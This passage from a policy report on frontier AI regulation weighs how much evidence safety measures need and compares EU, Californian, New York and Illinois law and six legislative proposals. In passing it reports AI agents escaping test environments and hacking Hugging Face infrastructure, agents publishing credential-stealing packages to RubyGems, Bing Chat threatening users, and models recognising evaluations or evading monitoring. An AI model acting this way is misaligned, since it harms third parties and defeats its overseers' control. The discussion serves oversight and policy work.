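The study is even less informative about individual measures. The "share of risk removed" is the combined effect of everything that organisations and governments might do. The researchers deliberately kept the description of this scenario short, so each expert may have imagined a different package. The scenario also assumes that the efforts are cost-effective, which is what anyone ranking the measures would need to find out. The differences between the risks are hard to interpret too. Competition has the largest fall, perhaps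 because the experts thought it easier to address, or because they imagined stronger measures against it.

Saeri and colleagues say they did not examine the measures' costs or side effects. They also did not ask which measures would work, which ones anyone should adopt or how hard each risk would be to reduce. They suggest a separate Delphi study on how effective and practical the measures are.

To rank measures against a single risk, that panel would need cost figures and an estimate of the share of the risk that each combination of measures removes. It would not have to agree on how likely or how large the disaster is. Developers could provide many of the costs now, since they know what they pay for computing and staff and how long they have held back their models.

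## How much evidence should a measure need before it is required?

Legislators may have to decide on most of these measures before anyone knows how well they work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that do nothing or cause harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may act too late. In July 2026, a panel of 40 scientists described the same dilemma in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Yoshua Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, so the two groups' agreement is weaker support than it looks.

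The panel cites a study in which the length of some software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continued while a legislature spent two years passing a law, the systems could complete such tasks 11 to 64 times longer than when it started.

Waiting does not automatically produce the evidence a shortlist needs. Although evidence of a danger tends to build up as models improve, with or without legislation, evidence about a measure appears only if developers use it and someone records the result. The United Nations panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, technical standards and company ethics codes, and found that they rarely measure their own real-world effect. Some have no way of measuring anything, and others measure only inputs.

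### The case for a high bar

A bad rule can last for years. Congress repealed the seat-belt interlock requirement after about a year, but drivers encountered the device every time they started their cars. Useless paperwork at a dozen AI companies would annoy very few voters, so legislators would have little reason to repeal the requirement.

Rules can also go out of date. Some laws cover developers based on how much computing they use to train a model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computing when it answers questions, which a training threshold does not count.

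A weak measure may even make people less careful. Suppose a law required every model to reach a minimum score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research showing that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflect a model's general ability. A developer could then pass by making its model more capable, and perhaps more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models, so both kinds would have passed under such a law.

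Arbel (2026) says in *Catalytic Regulation* that AI also has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt yet. Volvo introduced that belt in 1959, nine years before the United States required belts in new cars, and let competitors copy the design. A crash test shows within a second what a belt does, but no test shows how much a safety framework lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Classifiers probably come closest to the seat belt, but researchers have measured their effect on test attacks, not on real harm.

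Politicians and investors have used such arguments against particular laws. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI, and said that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. His firm may gain from such a delay because it invests in technology companies, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

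### Incentives before mandates

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes rewarding safety before requiring it. Rewards would be easier to get through Congress, and they could help developers find measures good enough to require.

Arbel's proposal includes tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy certified systems. Developers with a good safety record would get priority in government contracts, and a presidential medal and a public ranking would appeal to their pride. Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for working on rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit led them to spend some of it on these diseases, and regulators approved hundreds of drugs for them over the following decades.

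Some of the other precedents are weaker. Arbel notes that workplaces in a US safety recognition programme have injury rates about 50% below the industry average. But safer workplaces are more likely to apply and qualify, so the programme may not have caused much of the difference.

Incentives also don't avoid the measurement problem, because an official has to decide which models are safe before a government can give a tax credit for one. Arbel concedes that it is hard to tell safety research from work that only makes models more capable, and relies on audits to separate them. A mistaken incentive would probably do less harm than a bad mandate, although a government certificate on an unsafe model could still mislead buyers.

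The greater weakness of incentives is that a company can ignore them. Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. A public promise may not be enough either. According to Arbel, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team and then gave the team only 1 to 2%. Incentives are a good way to develop and try out measures, but they may never influence the developer with the weakest safeguards, whose model a criminal would be most likely to choose.

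### The case against a high bar

Casper and colleagues object that the companies facing regulation control much of the evidence. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report, so outside researchers could not learn which decisions caused the problem.

Some evidence may never exist because companies have a legal reason not to write it down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A law that requires such evidence before imposing a duty may therefore never impose it.

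Requiring strong evidence also favours measures against harms that are easy to measure. Researchers can count a model's openly hostile statements about a group, and developers can train the model not to make them. Subtler biases often survive this training and are harder to detect. A legislature that waited for good measurements might address the open hostility and miss the subtler biases.

Disasters without precedent are the extreme case. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine straight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight. Counting all 24 earlier flights by the shuttle fleet lowers that limit only to 12%. A few years without an AI catastrophe are equally weak evidence of safety, especially since the models keep changing.

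The tobacco industry exploited this kind of uncertainty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Tobacco companies publicly stressed the doubts even though their own research confirmed the harm. The first US rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The report adds, fairly, that AI companies do not necessarily share the tobacco companies' motives. But even a company with good intentions may have evidence of harm that regulators lack.

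Casper and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. "Process" rules govern how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules because they produce knowledge. The paper lists 15 goals for process rules, including registering models, documenting security measures and reporting incidents.

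This distinction is useful, but a process rule can still be burdensome. For example, requiring an independent assessment before each release could delay a model by weeks.

### What California's advisers recommended

Newsom commissioned the California report after vetoing SB 1047. In it, Bommasani and colleagues do not support or oppose any particular bill. They argue that evidence should include historical comparisons, simulations and tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, as well as observed harm. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

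The absence of a rule can be hard to reverse. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses in the design remained because too much already depended on it. A government that declines to regulate AI early may similarly find safety harder to add later.

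Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of a 2024 article calling for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticised the article for being vague and for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. But the two groups' positions are closer than this criticism suggests. Casper's group accepts that a lack of knowledge can justify postponing limits on what developers do. Bommasani's group supports introducing public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting now, partly because these measures would supply the missing evidence.

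### A bar that depends on cost and reversibility

Both groups can therefore require less evidence for measures that are cheap and easy to undo. A simple model shows how much cost and reversibility affect the amount of evidence needed.

Suppose a measure costs *c* a year. If it works, it prevents harm worth *b* a year for ten years. If it doesn't, the government pays *c* for each of the *k* years before it drops the measure. The measure is worth requiring if the chance that it works is higher than:

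*kc* ÷ (*kc* + 10 × (*b* − *c*))

The table uses invented figures for a measure that would prevent $100 million of harm a year if it worked:

| Cost per year | Confidence needed if a useless measure stays for ten years | Confidence needed if the government drops it after one year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| $50 million | 50% | 9% |

For the more expensive measure, reviewing the rule promptly lowers the confidence needed from 50% to 9%. This assumes that the review reaches the right answer and that the costs stop when the rule ends. A developer that loses customers to a competitor during a year of restrictions may not get them back, so a review date does not make every measure reversible.

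**Incident reporting** easily passes this test. It costs little, and a government could repeal it with little lasting damage. It is enough to show that companies know about incidents that outsiders do not, and that someone would act on the reports, without proof that reports reduce accidents, which even aviation lacks after fifty years. Australia's government learned of the breach of its Medicare portal only months later, which is good evidence of the information gap.

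Incident reports would also provide evidence about other measures. Bengio and colleagues say the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current practices reduce risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, also supports reporting systems that would generate evidence from frontier developers.

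The duty to report incidents could still be badly designed. Legislators have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who files it and who receives it. A vague definition would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. A company can also report fewer incidents by monitoring less, so each developer should have to state what share of its AI agents' activity it monitors.

**A halt on deployment** needs much better evidence. According to Business Standard, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that governments regulate frontier models much like aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block or withdraw models that fail. If a block cost a developer as much as the six-week delay at Anthropic, it might lose between $85 million and $775 million.

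The test's error rate is the most important thing to know. Suppose 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and the test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It would stop four dangerous models and, on average, 9.5 safe ones. That is about 3.4 halts for each dangerous model stopped, or $2.6 billion if every halt costs $775 million. The power to halt models would be worth having if a dangerous model caused $10 billion of harm on average, but not if it caused $1 billion.

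Nobody knows the real error rates, and they are harder to estimate when models can detect that they are being tested. A narrower power is easier to justify for now. For example, a regulator could halt a release for a few weeks after a specific finding, such as a jailbreak that reliably produces instructions for a weapon. The halt would then end unless the regulator published reasons for extending it.

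Regulators should need less evidence to stop an open release, because if they wrongly allow one, they cannot have the model withdrawn.

### Provisional duties

Legislators can also require a measure for a limited time while they find out whether it works. US pesticide regulation is a partial precedent. Regulators can register a product conditionally, which lets its maker sell it while gathering missing data, and they re-evaluate pesticides as knowledge improves. An AI law would impose a duty rather than grant a permission, but in both cases the government decides on incomplete evidence and requires the missing evidence to be gathered.

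A law might require incident reporting for three years. Before it took effect, the regulator would record how long each developer took to tell the people affected by an incident. The law would state the expected result, such as cutting the typical delay from months to a week. Developers would submit data in a common format, including near misses and the staff hours spent on reporting. Six months before the deadline, an evaluator who had not helped write the rule would publish the results.

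If the duty simply lapses at the deadline, developers can escape it by sending poor data, but if it continues automatically, the regulator has little reason to review it. One solution is to keep the duty in force until developers have supplied the data, and then let it lapse unless the evaluation finds a worthwhile effect.

Legislators can also agree in advance what each result will lead to. They might decide that outside monitoring will become compulsory if developers report fewer than half of the faults that inspectors plant. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree on such a rule, because each side expects the evidence to support its view.

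### Measuring an effect with a dozen developers

A conventional trial on the 12 companies whose safety frameworks METR compared could not show whether a measure prevents disasters. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and the measure halved it, researchers would need about 9,300 developer-years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that much data from 12 developers would take nearly 800 years.

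Researchers therefore have to study events that happen more often, preferably within each company. To test a new monitor for AI agents, a developer could keep its existing safeguards on all agent sessions and add the monitor to some of them at random. Reviewers who did not know which sessions had the monitor would check the logs for unauthorised actions. If these occurred in 2% of sessions without the monitor, and the monitor halved that rate, about 4,600 sessions would be enough to detect the effect. A large developer could probably run that many in a day, and no session would have less protection than before.

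This design does not work for whistleblower protection or incident reporting, which apply to a whole company. For these measures, the regulator could randomly divide the 12 developers into four groups of three and have one group start every six months. Researchers would compare each developer before and after it started, and also compare developers that had started with those that had not over the same months. An industry-wide change, such as a jump in models' abilities, is less likely to distort this second comparison. The last group would start 18 months after the first, so this would be a poor way to introduce an urgent measure.

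Researchers would also need an outcome that doesn't depend on a company's honesty. A reporting duty should increase the number of reported incidents even if the real number falls. Inspectors could plant harmless faults in a company's systems, with the help of a few staff, and record how many the company reports and how quickly. For whistleblower protection, researchers could ask employees in anonymous surveys whether they would report a serious danger.

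With so few companies, only a large effect would stand out, and developers that had not yet started might copy those that had. Even a clear result would only show an effect on unauthorised actions, reporting times or employees' willingness to speak. Legislators would still have to judge whether improvements in these make a catastrophe less likely.

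## Which measures are developers already required to take?

As of December 2026, developers of frontier AI have legal duties in the European Union and California, and narrower ones in South Korea and China. Laws in New York and Illinois start to apply on 1 January 2027. The EU and all three US states require developers to report serious incidents. For most other measures, the state laws let each developer choose what to do and require it to publish its choice. The EU's law goes further by requiring developers to reduce risk.

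### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations). Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks
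- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

These duties are broad, so the 2025 code of practice describes how developers can satisfy them. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, justifies that level, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk stays within it. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless, for example, the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

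Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Commission has indicated that it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and that signatories can count on "increased trust". OpenAI has signed the code.

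The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

### Which incidents must developers report to the EU?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, roughly 700 of them in the attack. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the law required it to tell either.

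The difficulty is the definition of a "serious incident". Legislators wrote it for AI systems, meaning finished products, and did not adapt it when they later added rules for the models inside them. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

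The Commission's guidelines and the code both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this addition covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because both documents' examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. This is the more sensible reading, since the AI Office can't supervise dangers it isn't told about, but neither document binds a court.

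It is also uncertain whether the act covers models that a company uses only internally, since it mainly applies to models on the EU market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released during the incident, was also involved, and this probably brought the whole incident within the act. If the incident had involved only internal models, OpenAI might not have had to report it. This could be a large gap, because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all.

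In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI did not report the incident. It has also not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. Because the definition is so unclear, developers largely decide which incidents to report to the regulator.

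Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the act. If they are right, the Commission cannot punish a developer for an accident during testing, however much damage the accident does.

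### California's SB 53

California's law has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year
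- publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, including how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- allow staff who work on these risks to report serious dangers without retaliation, and give them an anonymous channel inside the company

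The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten.

The definition of a critical safety incident is even narrower than the EU's. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to tell California that a foreign government had stolen its frontier model. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.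 The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer often could not judge with confidence whether the risk was materially higher.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If its framework called for a six-week delay, the delay would cost it about $85 million even on the low estimate given earlier. Breaking the promise would be cheaper even if a court counted 50 violations, because the fine would be at most $50 million. Damage to the company's reputation may be the stronger deterrent.

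Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and publish some basic facts about their models. But they cannot be fined under the act for failing to do so, because its civil penalty applies only to large developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for computing and revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the US law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act copies California's duty to publish a framework. However, developers have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that it occurred, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

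New York also gives its regulator more information, funding and authority. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The state's Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements without a new law. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

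Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it is the first US state AI law to require independent audits of developers' compliance. Otherwise it closely follows the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

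The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

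The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The pollution auditors in Gujarat worked under a similar arrangement before the trial there changed it.

### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

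California passed two laws in September 2026 that prepare for audits without requiring any. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but they have a mild incentive to do so. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court can consider an audit that meets the standards, though the audit does not decide the case.

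AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits that the law covers. They may not take on a client if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register.

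The two laws could help create a market of competent auditors, which barely exists today. They address the supply of auditors, but SB 53 creates no demand for them, because it only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. Random Lengths News reports that the governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws. In November, his advisers recommended mandatory independent testing.

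### The US federal government

No federal statute imposes comparable duties, but the federal government has recently had more influence over releases than any state. A June 2026 presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

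On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in *Lawfare*, a US publication on law and national security, describes these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

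A developer that has watched this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to join a voluntary programme, but the requirements for passing are much less clear. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is blocking releases on "unspecified criteria". *The Information* reported in early November that officials were refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether these checks have stopped anything dangerous, and developers cannot design safeguards to meet a standard they have not seen.

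### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. If a system is trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The developer must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. As written, these duties resemble the EU's, but the act's highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before fining anyone.

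China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. The rules deal mainly with illegal content, personal data and intellectual property, so they overlap only slightly with the measures in the American and European laws.

### Publishing a framework and meeting a standard

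A duty to publish requires a developer to write down what safety measures it will take and then take them, while a duty to meet a standard also requires those measures to be good enough. If one developer promises level four of the five levels of weight security described earlier in its framework, another promises level two, and both operate at level three, the first has broken the law under SB 53 and the second has not, although their models are equally well protected.

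A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise little. The law offers some protection against this, because customers, journalists and investors can compare the published frameworks, and California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a company can legally adopt a weak framework if it describes it honestly. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same distinction for audits, which can check whether a developer follows its framework or whether the framework is adequate. Illinois requires only the first kind of audit.

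The EU comes closer to setting a standard, since Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks and provide adequate security, and the Commission can reject a developer's view of what is adequate. But the developer still proposes the level of acceptable risk, and no court has yet ruled on how much a regulator can demand.

In the table, "required" means the developer must take the measure, and "disclosed" means the developer must describe its approach but can decide how much to do.

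| Measure | EU act and code | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027 or 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Required | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers | Required, but the developer chooses the method | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Filtering of training data | Optional | Absent | Absent | Absent |
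| Protection of weights against theft | Required | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Independent tests or audits | Tests required under the code, with exceptions | Disclosed | Disclosed | Audit of compliance required |
| Incident reporting | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Required, under a separate EU directive | Required | Absent from the act | Required |
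| Halting a release if the risk is too high | Required under the code | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |

Legislators have mostly required measures that are cheap and easy to check, and left developers to decide whether to adopt the expensive ones. This fits the argument that cheaper measures need less evidence to justify requiring them. As a result, none of the three states requires classifiers, the safeguards with the best direct evidence.

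### What the frameworks promise

Much therefore depends on the quality of the frameworks developers write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted these criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. In most frameworks, companies wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

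The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice among the 12 frameworks for every criterion. The gap was widest for governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. A law could therefore require much more than most developers now promise while requiring only what at least one of them has already promised.

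The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be more or less than what they do. One of the researchers helped develop the model of risk management behind the criteria, so another team might have weighted them differently. The study suggests that low scores may be natural in a field this young. It may be most useful as a baseline, because it came out just before SB 53 took effect, and repeating it would show whether frameworks improved under the law.

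### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. The overall score is an average on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0. These are the results for the overall grade and three of the areas:

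| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
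| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

Eight of the nine companies did better at sharing information than at assessing risk, and Meta got the same grade for both. This is roughly consistent with companies finding it easier to publish than to test, and it suggests that a duty to disclose will not by itself produce good risk assessments. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers preparations for keeping control of far more capable AI, and none got above a D+ in that area.

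The grades are expert opinions, and the panel members could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the seven experts disagreed. It also campaigns for limits on AI development, though it describes the panel as independent. Large gaps, such as the one between Anthropic and Mistral, are more trustworthy than the order of developers with close grades, such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

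Mistral, a French company, came last despite being based in the jurisdiction with the strictest law. It is too early to judge the AI Act by this result, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone. Developers seemed to respond to the approaching deadlines. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

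The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

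## How could a shortlist be made binding and kept up to date?

A legislature that wants to turn a shortlist into law has to decide how precisely to describe each measure, who sets the details, who checks compliance and who can stop a dangerous model. Proposals from the second half of 2026 differ greatly on these points. Government contracts, insurance and lawsuits can also put pressure on developers without a new safety law.

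### Rules and principles

A law can state a broad principle, such as that frontier AI must be safe and secure, or a specific rule, such as that developers must test each model with a particular protocol. According to Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) in *From Principles to Rules*, specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage companies to meet the letter of the rule rather than its purpose. They add that principles adapt better and suit cases in which the regulator doesn't know which behaviour would best serve its aim.

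Some box-ticking may have already begun. The commentator thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy of its own.

For each measure, Schuett and colleagues ask how specific the requirement should be, at most, and who should specify it. Their answers are quite different for incident reporting and for tests of misalignment.

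**Incident reporting** suits a fixed rule. The regulator knows it wants to hear about incidents quickly, and an inspector needs only two dates to check compliance. Legislators can write a 48-hour deadline into the law because it makes as much sense for next year's models as for this year's.

The definition of an incident needs more flexibility. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A regulator could instead publish a list of examples at the start and add to it as new kinds of incident appear.

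**Tests for misalignment** do not suit a fixed rule, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and a developer could train its models to pass a fixed protocol. The law could instead require the developer to show that the risk from misalignment is acceptably low. The developer would propose the tests, since it knows the model best, and the regulator could reject them.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. They expect the law to become more specific over time. Their advice rests on seven assumptions, one of which is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If the assumptions are wrong, they say, a more rule-based approach might be better.

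In the United States, the regulator may not yet be able to do either job. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the federal centre that corresponds to UK AISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. The centre's funding is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic alone spent in 2025. An agency of that size could check whether reports arrive on time, but it would struggle to argue with several companies about whether their evidence is good enough. Until it has more staff, a crude but enforceable rule may protect people better than a principle that the agency lacks the people to apply.

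### Six proposals

Two of the six proposals come from heads of AI companies. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a developer-funded standards body, according to TechCentral. On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail. Anthropic had already given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers.

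The other three come from outside the industry, and none of the six is law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a blueprint for federal law in August. On 18 November, California released recommendations that state officials had drawn up with four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. The same day, the British House of Commons published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

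| Proposal | What developers must do | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first | A body that developers fund and the US government backs | The same body | Nobody at first; later the body, because models would have to pass |
| ARI | Publish a safety framework that meets federal minimums | A federal regulator, on a fixed cycle | Government examiners, later with accredited firms | Senior federal officials for 72 hours, then a court |
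| Anthropic's draft bill | Test models, publish safety plans, report major incidents, protect whistleblowers | Largely the developer, in its safety plan | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| California | Meet state standards, accept independent testing, be able to shut models down | The state | Licensed auditors | State officials, subject to court review |
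| House of Commons committee | Substantiate safety claims, give evaluators access, report incidents | Ministers, with evidence from AISI | Independent evaluators | A new regulator |
| Amodei | Assess risks before training, internal use and release; admit embedded evaluators; wait before using a model to improve its successor | Left open | A government agency or approved third parties | A government authority |

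### What the proposals have in common

All six proposals include tests or reviews by someone outside the company. All except Hassabis's, which focuses on tests before release, include incident reporting. There is therefore more agreement on these two measures than the RAND panel's division over compulsory audits would suggest, although the proposals' sponsors are not a representative sample.

Four of the six (ARI's, California's, the Commons committee's and Amodei's) explicitly cover models that a company trains or uses internally. This would close a gap in the EU's law, which may not cover a model before it reaches the market. None of the six seems to require classifiers by name, so a regulator would have to add them in later standards, even though they have the best direct evidence of any measure.

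The British committee started from what the law lacks. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the ten gaps that the committee found in UK safeguards. They fall into three groups:

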